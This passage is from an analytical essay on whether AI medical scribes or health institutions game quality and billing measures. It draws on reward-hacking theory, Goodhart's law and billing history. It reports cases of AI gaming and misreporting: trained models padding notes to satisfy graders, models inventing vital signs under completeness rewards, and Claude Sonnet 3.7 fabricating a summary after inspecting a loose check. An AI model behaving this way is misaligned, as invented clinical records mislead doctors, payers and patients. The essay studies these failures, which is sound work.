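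On a strict reading, a scribe games its specification only if its developers gave it an objective that the false line satisfies, either in training or in its instructions. This reading is more useful here because, under the broad one, people who blame the model and people who blame the institution could agree on every fact and disagree only about terminology.

Even on the strict reading, the model is not at fault. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a developer can get the specification wrong without writing a bad reward.

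### When a measure can be hacked

Machine learning researchers often call the same failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. For a scribe, a policy is a way of turning conversations into notes. If J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) is what it earns under another, the two functions are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that:

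**J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)**

In words, a switch from π to π′ makes things better by one standard and worse by the other.

The smoking measure is hackable in this sense if the other standard is accuracy, because a less accurate scribe can produce a higher score. At the hypothetical clinic, a scribe that captured 95% of real advice and wrongly recorded advice for 2% of the smokers who received none would produce a score of 57.8% and 38 wrong records. If it wrongly recorded advice for 10% of those smokers, it would produce a score of 61.0% and 70 wrong records.

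The result changes if the score is compared with care instead of accuracy. If the scribe has no effect on what doctors do, they advise 600 smokers however it writes its notes. No policy open to the scribe then does worse on care, so the two standards are unhackable. The scribe can raise its score by writing less accurate notes, but it can worsen care only indirectly, for instance if a false entry removes a reminder to discuss smoking at the next visit. A clinic has more options, because its policies include how its doctors spend the visit.

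Showing that a measure is hackable does little to show that the model is gaming it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including partly random ones, two reward functions are always hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost no practical measure meets either condition. The argument against the model needs evidence of optimisation, which they describe as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward on the imperfect measure. One of their opening examples of such a search going wrong involves institutions, namely universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look selective.

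Under a later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy optimised for an imperfect measure is reward hacking if it does worse on the true objective than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one, since a measure can pass even if it sometimes ranks two policies wrongly.

Once a baseline is chosen, whether a scribe is an improvement depends on how much harm a false entry does relative to an omission. Compared with the clinic's old notes, the scribe is better if all errors count equally, because wrong records fell from 188 to 70. But missing entries fell by 150 while false ones rose by 32, so the scribe is worse if one false entry does more harm than about 4.7 omissions. An insurer worried about paying for care that nobody gave might weigh false entries that heavily, while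 a doctor who wants a full history might not.

### Training on a reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning is the most direct way to steer a scribe. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the system samples several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a simple text comparison or another AI model. A model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, because it produces no successful answers to reinforce. By the same reasoning, training can make invented findings common only if the model already invents them occasionally.

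OpenAI is closing this service. Brendan Fortuner, head of engineering at the scribe company Ambience Healthcare in San Francisco, described in unusual detail what happened when his company used it in *Cracking the Medical Code*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Ambience first trained a model to read a visit transcript and list the right ICD-10 codes, the more than 70,000 standard codes for diagnoses. The reward was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed codes that are right) with recall (the share of right codes that the model listed). The grader used string matching, so a code counted only if it matched the label exactly. Fortuner prefers this method because it takes little compute and is hard to hack.

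Ambience Healthcare (2025) compared a trained model with 18 board-certified physicians on test cases that at least four expert clinicians had labelled by consensus. Before training, models scored about 35% and the physicians about 45%. The trained model beat the physicians by 12 points, which Ambience reports as a 27% relative improvement. Expert annotators agreed with one another only 80–85% of the time by the same measure, and Ambience took this as the ceiling.

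Padding the list with random codes would have lowered the F1 score, so this reward was much safer than one that counted diagnoses, but it could still favour guesses. Suppose a patient has five conditions and the model has listed four codes, three of them right, for an F1 of 0.67. Another code would raise F1 to 0.80 if it were right and lower it to 0.60 if it were wrong, so adding it raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Training on F1 could therefore produce some diagnoses that are more likely wrong than right, even with no payer's measure involved. Ben Shahshahani, Cleveland Clinic's chief AI officer, pointed out in the same interview that overcoding carries legal penalties, but plain F1 gives false and missing codes equal weight.

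Ambience then tried the method on the physical-exam section of the note, which lists findings for each body system in short phrases. Two correct notes can use different words, so Ambience used an AI grader with a rubric instead of string matching. The reward was again F1. The model learned to state the same correct finding several times in different ways, which raised its precision.

An invented example shows how repeating correct findings raises the score. If a patient has five findings and a draft includes four of them plus two wrong ones, its precision is 4/6, or 0.67, its recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. If the model states each right finding three times, 12 of its 14 statements are right, so precision rises to 0.86 and F1 to 0.83. Recall stays at 0.80, and both wrong findings are still in the note.

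Ambience added a penalty for redundancy. Scores stayed high, but the model drifted from professional language, writing phrases such as "Grandpa's heart sounds good". The rubric had covered clinical quality but not style. Ambience changed the grader to weight clinical quality at 75% and clinical style at 25%, and clinicians preferred the resulting notes.

This is specification gaming even on the strict reading, because training on Ambience's objective led the model to exploit loopholes that satisfied the grader but made the notes worse. But neither loophole led the model to record care that had not happened. Fortuner also called the exam work a "learning experiment", so the flawed versions may never have written notes for real patients. Both problems were also easy to spot, because a repetitive or folksy note looks wrong, whereas an invented line about smoking advice would look like good documentation.

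The codes can also influence the text. Ambience Healthcare says that its model identifies the codes first and that its scribe uses them to write the note. If a code is wrong, the scribe might write a sentence that supports it, and reviewers could not then rely on the note to check the code.

### Rewards for complete notes

Researchers at Abridge, another scribe company, have shown that a reward for thorough notes can teach a model to invent findings. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), they had one AI model write notes from a public set of visit transcripts and another grade them for completeness. The grader gave up to two points for each of nine elements, such as the history, the vital signs and the plan, for a maximum of 18. It could see the transcript, but its rubric covered whether the note documented each element and did not mention invented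 findings.

They trained the note-writing model to score well with this grader. A stronger AI model, acting as the reference, then judged 1,600 notes from each version of the note-writing model for accuracy and overall acceptability.

| Note-writing model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Notes with any substantive fabrication | Reference score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.81% | 71.9% | 12.36 |
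| Trained on the original rubric | 22.12% | 90.3% | 10.25 |
| Trained on a rubric revised after a check of eight ordinary notes | 17.38% | 90.3% | 10.70 |
| Trained on a rubric revised after a check of eight notes chosen to expose its flaws | 0.19% | 65.3% | 12.62 |

Training on completeness made notes with three or more invented vital signs about 27 times as common. Checking eight ordinary notes beforehand did little to prevent this, because only 0.81% of notes had the problem at that stage, which gave eight notes about a 6% chance of including one. Dandapanthula and colleagues got much better results by drawing the notes mainly from a model they had already trained on the flawed rubric, which made its errors easy to find.

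In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and exact figures for breathing, temperature and oxygen. The completeness grader gave the note 18 out of 18. The reference model counted six invented values and 12 unsupported claims.

A second run with newer models gave a similar result. Even after a revision based on ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. The 19.8% figure is imprecise (95% interval 4.7% to 42.2%) because the researchers repeated the training only three times. Both runs used small open models, not Abridge's product, and no physicians judged the notes. A commercial developer would probably also write a less naive rubric. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of reward can lead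 a model to invent vital signs, but they don't show that any scribe on the market does so.

A different reward had the opposite effect. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oracle's health AI group, split each conversation and draft into factual claims. It rewarded the model for including claims from the conversation and for avoiding claims that the conversation did not support. On held-out conversations, the share of the notes' claims that were supported rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, and the share of the conversation's claims that reached the notes rose from 64.6% to 69.2%.

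Oracle's result is partly circular, because the same tool supplied the reward and measured the improvement. A separate AI model compared the notes and identified fewer invented statements after training, but it preferred the trained and untrained models' notes about equally often on factual accuracy. Still, reward training evidently does not have to increase false credit. That depends on whether the grader deducts points for statements that the conversation doesn't support.

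### Whether the reward was a payer's measure

Defenders of the model can reply that none of these developers trained on a payer's quality measure, such as the number of patients who received help to stop smoking. Ambience rewarded agreement with labelled codes and, for the exam section, high scores on a note rubric. Abridge's researchers rewarded completeness, and Oracle's rewarded agreement with the conversation. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a clinical model in simulated consultations, gives documentation one ninth of the weight in its main score and grades it with a standard instrument for note quality.

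No scribe vendor is known to have disclosed training a model on quality-measure results. Abridge says it evaluated its December 2025 model updates for gains in note quality. Navina's software shows clinicians evidence for closing care gaps, and the company advertises increases of 7–24% on individual quality measures among its customers. But a product can raise those measures without anyone having trained a model on them. Jhaveri and colleagues come closest to describing such training. They mention "guideline adherence or billing preferences" as objectives that their method could incorporate, but they did not use either.

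The lack of published examples is only weak evidence that vendors don't train their models on quality measures, since they have little reason to publish their rewards. Such training would not be technically hard. Real quality results are a poor training signal because they arrive months late and combine many visits, but the rules for the measures are public. A developer could write a grader that checks whether each draft contains what a measure requires, and it would take about as little computing as Ambience's string matching.

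The experiment with vital signs suggests that a model can produce false credit on a quality measure without training on it, contrary to another assumption in the reply. The quality measure for blood pressure control requires a reading below 140/90, and the invented 120/80 would meet it. The researchers had rewarded completeness, but completeness rubrics and quality measures both give credit for documented facts, so a model that games a rubric can raise quality scores by accident.

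Something similar may apply to counselling. Dandapanthula and colleagues had an AI model revise the rubric using the notes chosen to expose its flaws, and the new version included an instruction not to credit notes that "add standard counseling". The researchers required the model to base every change on an error in the notes but allowed it to generalise from that error, so at least one of the eight notes may have contained invented counselling. They did not report how often this happened.

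The argument against the model is stronger if its third premise concerns a documentation rubric instead of the payer's measure. In that version, training steers the model towards fuller notes, some of the extra content is false, and the quality score rises as a side effect. The model would then be gaming the rubric its developers wrote. Whether this happens in commercial scribes depends on how their graders treat unsupported statements, and vendors have published little about that.

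### A criterion in the prompt

A developer can also steer a model without training it, by putting a criterion in its instructions. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) described an early form of this. In one example, a model that writes social media posts to attract engagement receives data on how its earlier posts performed and makes the next ones more controversial. Engagement and toxicity both rise, although nobody has retrained the model.

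A scribe that drafts each note once and receives no score has no such feedback loop. One would arise if the software graded the draft against a measure and had the scribe revise it.

More recent work shows that a model can game a criterion without repeated feedback on its results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. The setting closest to a scribe's work is data entry. The model had to complete several tasks and save its answers, but the file for one task, usually summarizing an article, was empty. The instructions said that a loose check would confirm only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the code for the check and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

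A note template with a space for smoking advice can pose much the same problem when the doctor gave none. Whether a false entry counts as specification gaming depends on the wording of the scribe's prompt. If the prompt requires every smoker's note to include counselling, a false entry satisfies the instruction and meets the strict definition of specification gaming. It is an error if the prompt tells the scribe to record advice whenever the doctor gives it, because the entry then breaks the instruction.

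Even a section heading may lead a model to invent content. The prompt in the Abridge experiments limited the note to information from the visit but also called for a section on vital signs, which the untrained models sometimes filled with invented numbers. Section headings may also explain why two of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, though the vendors' prompts are not public.

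Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that earlier training affects how models respond to such criteria. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning, and the later versions gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often. A scribe vendor that built on such a model might inherit the tendency even if it did no reinforcement learning itself. However, the increase was much smaller outside programming, and newer models may behave differently. In the data-entry test, telling models to skip any task they could not solve reduced the rate of gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%.

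These results show that a prompt could make a scribe produce false credit, but not that any vendor's prompt does. None of the eight settings involved clinical notes, and the models in the data-entry test could inspect the check, which a scribe normally cannot do.

### Habits learned from clinicians' notes

An AI scribe can also produce lines that satisfy payers because the notes it learned from contained them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model many inputs paired with finished outputs, and the aim, Fortuner told The Cognitive Revolution, is for the model to mimic those examples. If the examples are transcripts paired with the notes that doctors signed, the model will learn the doctors' habits as well as their medical knowledge.

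Some of those habits are bad. One is the blanket statement that all other body systems were negative, which Berdahl and colleagues found in more than half of the emergency department notes they checked. Until 2023, the billing level for an American emergency visit depended partly on how much history and examination the doctor documented, so doctors had a financial reason to write such statements. A model that learned from these notes could easily reproduce the statement even when the doctor asked about only two systems.

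The same could happen with smoking advice. Suppose doctors at a hospital use a template that inserts "Advised to stop smoking" for many smokers, so the line appears in the notes of 30% of those who got no advice. A model that copied this pattern exactly would give the hypothetical clinic 120 false entries among its 400 unadvised smokers, even though nobody had told the model about the measure or rewarded it for the line. Imitation tends to reproduce the rate of false entries in the examples, but a badly designed reward can push it far higher, as the completeness rubric did.

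Developers can continue the process after doctors start using a scribe. Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), of Abridge, worked with the University of Massachusetts Amherst on a way to train summarising models on people's edits. The method uses both the model's original text and the edited version, so the model learns from what people change and what they leave alone. If doctors delete errors that make them look bad and overlook errors that help their scores, a model trained on their edits would learn to make more of the second kind.

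There is no direct evidence that payer-driven habits have reached commercial scribes in this way. Getting it would require comparing a vendor's training notes with recordings of the same visits, and vendors do not publish those notes. The Abridge experiments offer suggestive evidence, because the untrained models invented vital signs before anyone had rewarded them for completeness. The published example, from a later version, also contains the textbook normal values that a template might insert, but a model could have learned a value like 120/80 from any medical textbook.

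Whether imitation counts as specification gaming depends on which specification is meant. The model was trained to match clinicians' notes, but its developers wanted accurate ones. When it copies a common habit and writes a false line, it meets the training objective but not the developers' aim, so it could be said to game the imitation task. It is not gaming the quality measure, which played no part in its training. Any influence the measure had on the line came earlier, through the clinicians who wrote the original notes and the organisations that gave them templates and rewarded their scores.

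## The view that institutions are gaming their measures

On the institutional view, the clinic or health system is optimising its scores, and the AI scribe is one of the means it uses, along with templates, on-screen reminders and staff who search charts for missing codes. Hospitals and insurers wanted certain lines in the record long before anyone trained a model on it. An organisation that earns money from a high score has a reason to keep whichever of these methods raises it. Even if a vendor made its scribe perfectly faithful, the organisation would still have a reason to raise its score and could use other methods.

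Companies that sell AI billing tools hold a version of this view. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the cost of such tools at about $942 million over two years and said that treatment had not increased to match. The vendors replied that the billing system, not AI, is the problem, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The vendors have a financial interest in this position, but researchers with nothing to sell also attribute much of the problem to how American health care pays for documentation.

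### The argument from billing

Dai and colleagues argue that health systems increasingly buy AI scribes for the revenue. Insurers do not reimburse clinics directly for a scribe, so the income from fuller coding helps pay for the subscription. Dai and colleagues expect the gain to be temporary, because insurers respond by cutting rates or lowering the billing level of individual claims.

Clinics might join in anyway. Suppose half the clinics in a region adopt scribes and bill 4% more for the same visits. If insurers cut every clinic's rates by about 2% to hold total spending steady, the adopters earn about 2% more than before and the rest earn about 2% less. Once the rest adopt too, a further cut returns every clinic to its original income, minus the cost of the scribe subscription. This can happen without any dishonesty, and a clinic can't avoid the loss by staying out. Dai and colleagues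 warn that late adopters may miss the early gains and then work under the lower rates.

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, make a related argument in *Unintended Consequences of Using Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Billing* (JAMA Health Forum, January 2026). They expect the organisation that adopts the scribe to "capture much, if not all, of the additional spending", according to *AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs but Could Also Raise Healthcare Costs* (2026). The extra documentation may do no more than justify "a more lucrative service code" for an otherwise identical visit, according to a passage quoted in Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*.

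In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash describes a patient who comes for a preventive visit, which the scribe's documentation turns into a visit about a medical problem. The patient may find out only when a larger bill arrives. This can happen even when the scribe makes no mistake. If the patient mentioned a sore shoulder at her annual check-up, the note should include it, and the organisation decides whether to charge her for it.

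Both papers are mainly about billing, and neither measures how scribes affect quality scores. Dai and colleagues mention quality bonuses only as one way an insurer might share its revenue with doctors. Their reasoning applies to quality measures to the extent that these rely on the same notes and coders as billing, but the payments work differently.

### How the money reaches the note

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit or procedure, and for hospital stays it usually pays according to the patient's diagnosis and severity. A fuller note can support a higher billing level, and the extra payment goes directly to the clinic or hospital. The insurer bears that cost, so it has a reason to check claims. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began lowering many claims at the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported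 them.

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer's interest reverses, because Medicare pays it more for members with more recorded illness. The clinic benefits only if its contract passes on some of that extra money, for example through a fixed payment per patient or a share of savings. If the insurer pays the clinic per visit, the clinic may receive almost none of it.

This reversal underlies AHA's complaint about how insurers describe their own members. It cites a 2025 report in which Medicare's advisory commission found that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. AHA represents the hospitals that insurers accuse of upcoding, but the pattern it describes is what the institutional view predicts. The same insurer can want a diagnosis left out of one patient's record and added to another's, depending on who pays for it.

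Quality bonuses can give the insurer and the clinic a shared interest in better quality scores. For example, a recorded offer of help to stop smoking improves the rating of the insurer's plan and may earn the clinic a payment from the insurer.

| | Fee-for-service | Medicare Advantage risk payments | Quality bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fuller note can raise | Visit level or hospital severity group | Patients' risk scores | Share of patients counted as receiving a service |
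| Who gains first | Clinic or hospital | Insurer | Insurer, or the clinician under MIPS |
| How others share in it | Pay tied to work relative value units | Contracts that share the plan's revenue | Plans' incentive payments to practices |
| Who has a reason to object | Insurer | Medicare | Medicare, and rival plans that lose a star |
| Usual response | Audits, lower claim levels, lower rates | Adjusted risk scores, audits | Data audits, recalculated thresholds |

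An insurer that receives a claim for an overstated visit has both the note and a motive to challenge it, but an insurer that receives data overstating a clinic's smoking advice would lose by challenging the false credit. NCQA's audits are unlikely to catch it either, because the code matches the false note.

Fee-for-service pays more for each higher code, so every note matters a little, whereas star ratings pay when a plan reaches a threshold. A plan just below four stars has a strong reason to find a few more patients who can count towards a measure, while a plan comfortably above four may gain almost nothing from them. Pressure on quality measures should therefore be strongest where an organisation knows it is close to a threshold.

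The clinician at the end of the chain may feel none of this financial pressure. A salaried doctor earns the same whether or not her note mentions smoking, so her employer has to influence the note by some means other than pay. Hospitals were already doing this before AI scribes arrived. Dai and colleagues cite alerts in Epic, a widely used records system, that remind clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment.

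### Records and rewards before AI

The institutional view draws its strongest support from history, because organisations were raising documentation-based scores for years without any help from language models.

In 2010 Mark Chassin, then president of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *Accountability Measures* with three co-authors in the New England Journal of Medicine. The article set out four criteria for measures used to hold hospitals to account. One was that a measure must accurately capture whether the patient received the care that the evidence supports. The measures for advice to stop smoking and for discharge instructions to patients with heart failure both failed this criterion. A hospital could satisfy either one with an entry in the record, even if no one had counselled the patient properly or checked that she understood what to do at home.

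Chassin and his co-authors judged how the measures worked but did not count the hospitals that had taken the easy route. Still, three of the four worked for the Joint Commission, which had used these measures itself, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

The payments for smoking advice that Szatkowski and colleagues studied in England were part of the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied a large part of general practices' income to recorded quality. Practices could leave a patient out of a measure if, for example, the patient refused treatment or did not respond to repeated invitations. This exception reporting protects patients from pressure and doctors from unfair penalties, but it can also raise a score. If 80 of 100 patients meet a target, the practice scores 80%. If it excludes 10 of the 20 who do not, it scores 89% without treating anyone else.

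*Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2006) analysed the first year's results from 8,105 English practices. The median practice met its targets for 83.4% of eligible patients and excluded about 6% through exception reporting. Exception reporting predicted achievement better than any other factor examined, and 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of their patients. A 2008 study by Doran and colleagues found a median exclusion rate of 5.3% and little evidence of widespread gaming. Every practice could have used exclusions to improve its results, but only a few appear to have done so heavily, so the existence of an incentive is not enough to infer gaming.

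A stronger test came in 2014, when the National Health Service removed the payments for some of the framework's measures. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 of these measures in 2,819 practices. In the first year, recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points. Two measures that relied on laboratory results, which enter the record automatically, fell by about 11 and 12 points.

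The fall in tests suggests that some real care was lost. But English doctors are unlikely to have abruptly stopped talking to most of these patients about diet and exercise, so most of the fall in recorded advice was probably a change in what they wrote down. That fall is very good evidence that payment drives the recording of advice, but much weaker evidence that the earlier entries were false. Doctors may have kept giving the advice and stopped recording it, as the better-capture view predicts.

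American hospital billing changed in a similar direction. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) that the number of Medicare stays that hospitals billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between the 2014 and 2019 financial years, while the number at the other levels fell. By 2019 the highest level accounted for nearly half of Medicare's spending on hospital stays.

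The average stay at the highest level became shorter, while the average across all stays hardly changed. If patients had become sicker, they would probably have stayed longer. More than half of the highest-level stays in 2019 qualified because of a single diagnosis. This looks like hospitals moving milder cases up a level, but the Inspector General analysed claims and did not review the patients' records. American hospitals also switched to the far more detailed ICD-10 codes in October 2015, in the middle of the period, and this change alone may have raised recorded severity.

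Dafny (2005) addressed that kind of problem in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, using a 1988 change in Medicare's rules that sharply altered the prices of 43% of its admissions. Prices rose much more for some diagnoses than for others, so she could compare them over the same years. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. She found little sign that they gave those patients more intensive or better care. Sicker patients or better software would not explain why the shift in coding followed the prices.

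### Four ways a score and care come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal, only some of which involve gaming.

Regressional Goodhart arises because any score mixes the thing of interest with other influences, so whoever selects high scorers also selects for those other influences. Suppose clinics' scores depend on how often their doctors give advice and on how well they record it, and that the two are independent. The best simple estimate of a clinic's care is then:

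**care above average = score above average × V(care) / (V(care) + V(recording))**

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If both influences have a standard deviation of 10 points, a clinic that scores 20 points above average probably gives advice at a rate 10 points above average. Now suppose half the clinics adopt a scribe that adds 18 points to their scores, and adoption is unrelated to how often they give advice. The variance from recording rises from 100 to 181, and a clinic that scores 20 points above average now probably gives advice at a rate only about 7 points above average. An insurer that pays bonuses to the top scorers will increasingly reward the use of scribes, even though no clinic has tried to game the measure.

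In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held over the usual range no longer holds at extreme values. When doctors typed their own notes, a note that listed six counselling topics probably meant a long conversation, because each line took effort. An AI scribe can produce such a list after every visit. An insurer's experience with typed notes is therefore little help in judging a clinic where nearly every record mentions diet, exercise, alcohol, sleep, smoking and falls. Extremal Goodhart may matter for clinics with scores close to 100%, but it doesn't explain why their scores rose that high.

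Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Records normally carry information about advice because giving advice leads to a record, but adding a record does not cause a conversation. A template that inserts "Advised to stop smoking" raises the score without making that conversation any more likely. Similarly, adding a chronic illness to a patient's file makes the clinic's outcomes look better after risk adjustment but has no effect on how well the patient recovers.

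Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own aims and acts on its knowledge of how the measure works. A health system would be an example if it had coders search the notes of patients in bonus-paying plans for any mention of smoking, ignored other patients' notes, and stopped once it reached the threshold. The few English practices with very high exclusion rates may be another example, although some may have had unusual patients.

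The institutional view depends on adversarial Goodhart, usually with causal Goodhart as its method. The hospitals in Dafny's study fit both, since they changed their coding in response to prices without changing care to match. The case against the hypothetical clinic is weaker. Its scribe added 182 patients to the count, 150 of whom had received advice. Those 150 make the clinic look better than its neighbour for reasons unrelated to care, which is regressional Goodhart. The 32 false entries are causal if a template or prompt produced them, and become adversarial only if the clinic chose or kept that template because of what it earned. Showing that an institution is gaming its measures therefore requires evidence of such a choice, as well as a score that has drifted away from care.

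### If the incentives are old

Medicare was paying more for sicker patients decades before AI scribes existed, and Medicare Advantage plans were already earning star bonuses. An unchanged incentive cannot by itself explain why scores or billing should rise in the months after a clinic adopts a scribe. This objection is correct, but it weakens the view that institutions are gaming their measures less than it seems to, because the scribe makes it easier to respond to the incentive.

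Suppose recording a conversation about smoking earns a clinic 50 cents in expected bonuses, but typing the line takes a doctor 20 seconds, which costs the clinic about a dollar. The line isn't worth writing until a scribe cuts that cost to almost nothing, and then it gets written even though the bonus is still 50 cents. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on its workshop of health systems, insurers and technology companies, says that providers have a standing incentive to document as completely as they can because documentation determines payment. A tool that makes complete documentation cheap should raise billing even if every line is true.

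The line would also appear if there were no bonus, because AI drafting gives a fuller record to doctors who wanted one but not enough to type it themselves in the evening. A rise after adoption fits both the institutional view and the better-capture view, so its timing favours neither. But the institutional view also predicts that entries that bring in money will increase faster than equally true entries that don't.

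Evidence about the timing is also thin. Insurers at the PHTI workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as clinics switched the tools on. A change in the software explains an immediate rise more easily than managers gradually learning what pays, unless the organisation had already set up the software with billing in mind. By contrast, *AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs but Could Also Raise Healthcare Costs* reports that the gains at UCSF seemed to grow as doctors got used to the scribe. The doctors may have been learning to bill more fully, or just to fit in more patients. Axios reports that insurers and providers at the workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025, but that good data for that year did not yet exist. Nong and Neprash are leading what Nong calls the first nationwide study of scribes' effects on spending, which the University of Minnesota expects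 to be complete in December 2026.

The arrival of scribes looks like the opposite experiment to the 1988 price change. Hospitals changed their coding in 1988 because prices changed, even though their tools stayed the same. Coding appears to have changed again now that scribes have given hospitals new tools, with most of the incentives unchanged. A rise that needs both a reward and an easy way to earn it has two causes, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one.

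### The accidental gain

An organisation might also buy a scribe for reasons unrelated to its scores and still see them rise. Ben Shahshahani of Cleveland Clinic told The Cognitive Revolution that the hospital system wanted to reduce burnout and give doctors their time back. He said better documentation also turned out to improve coding and revenue, but that this "wasn't our initial focus". He was speaking alongside the vendor's head of engineering, and a hospital executive has good legal reasons not to describe a scribe as a billing tool. But the rollout fits his account, since Cleveland Clinic required its doctors to try the scribe only once and about 75% of 4,000 physicians chose to keep using it.

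Other buyers gave similar reasons. PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) draws on meetings with executives from health systems and AI companies and identifies burnout as the main reason for most purchases. One participant said the doctors were "immensely happy", which was strategy enough, and that the return on investment could be worked out later. Money was usually a secondary goal, though organisations were "eager to see financial impact" from more patients and fuller documentation. At least one buyer had quality measures in mind. Ochsner Health was exploring whether scribes could help it manage quality metrics, which might mean treating patients better or recording more of what it already did.

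A purely financial motive also looks doubtful, at least in outpatient clinics, because scribes may cost more than they bring in through extra billing. Neprash told NIHCM that scribes cost $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. The extra billing that Holmgren and colleagues found at UCSF would cover between about half and 85% of that at Medicare's rates. Private insurers generally pay more, but in *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Holmgren told Healthcare Brew that office visits are not where large health systems make their money. PHTI cites a much higher estimate of $1,004 per provider per month, which would cover the fee two or three times over, but it comes from a report hosted by the scribe company Suki. Billing alone would be reason enough to buy a scribe only for a health system that believed the higher estimate.

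Motives can also change after the purchase. A hospital may buy a scribe to help its doctors, notice a year later that income has risen, and write the higher figure into its next budget. Neprash warns that organisations could press clinicians to see more patients to recover the cost of the subscription. When an organisation comes to rely on a gain it didn't seek, whether this counts as Goodharting depends on what the organisation does to keep that gain.

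An institution can Goodhart a measure without planning to, because keeping something that scores well exerts optimisation pressure even if it first appeared by luck. Suppose the hypothetical clinic adopted its scribe only to get its doctors home earlier. The first-year rise to 61.0%, including the part that comes from false entries, is then an accident. In the second year the vendor offers an update that cuts false entries back to their old rate and still captures as much real advice. The score would fall to 57.8%. If the clinic refuses the update to protect its bonus, it is now choosing to keep false credit. Installing the update would still leave it with 15.0 points of its accidental gain, which are legitimate because they come from patients who did get advice.

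Goodhart's law can reasonably be taken to cover only people's responses to a reward, which excludes gains that would have happened without the reward. On that reading, the law doesn't apply to the clinic in its first year, but it can still apply when the clinic refuses the update, because without the bonus it would have had no reason to refuse.

Few organisations will face such a clear choice, and more often nobody checks the notes. A clinic that never compares its notes with what happened in the visit, whatever the effect on its income, is careless but is not optimising its records. If a clinic instead investigates its notes only when claims are denied or scores drop, it corrects the errors that lose it money and keeps the ones that make it money. Over several years, that could produce a good deal of false credit without anyone having decided to seek it.

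## How to tell which part of the system is optimising

When a note wrongly records that a doctor advised a smoker to quit, the error looks the same whether it came from a training reward, a template or a chance mishearing. But people who blame the model and people who blame the institution should expect different results if the measure changed, and researchers can check which occur.

### Asking what would change

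*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

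"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will start heading left. It would also head left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the mouse learned that the ice usually carried it the wrong way. An experimenter who makes these changes and sees the mouse adapt can infer that it chooses its direction to get the cheese.

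The method also separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was. The equivalent test for a clinic would be to end the bonus but keep publishing the score. If the clinic then ignored changes to the coding rules, it had only wanted the money. If it kept adapting to them, it also cared about the score, perhaps for its reputation.

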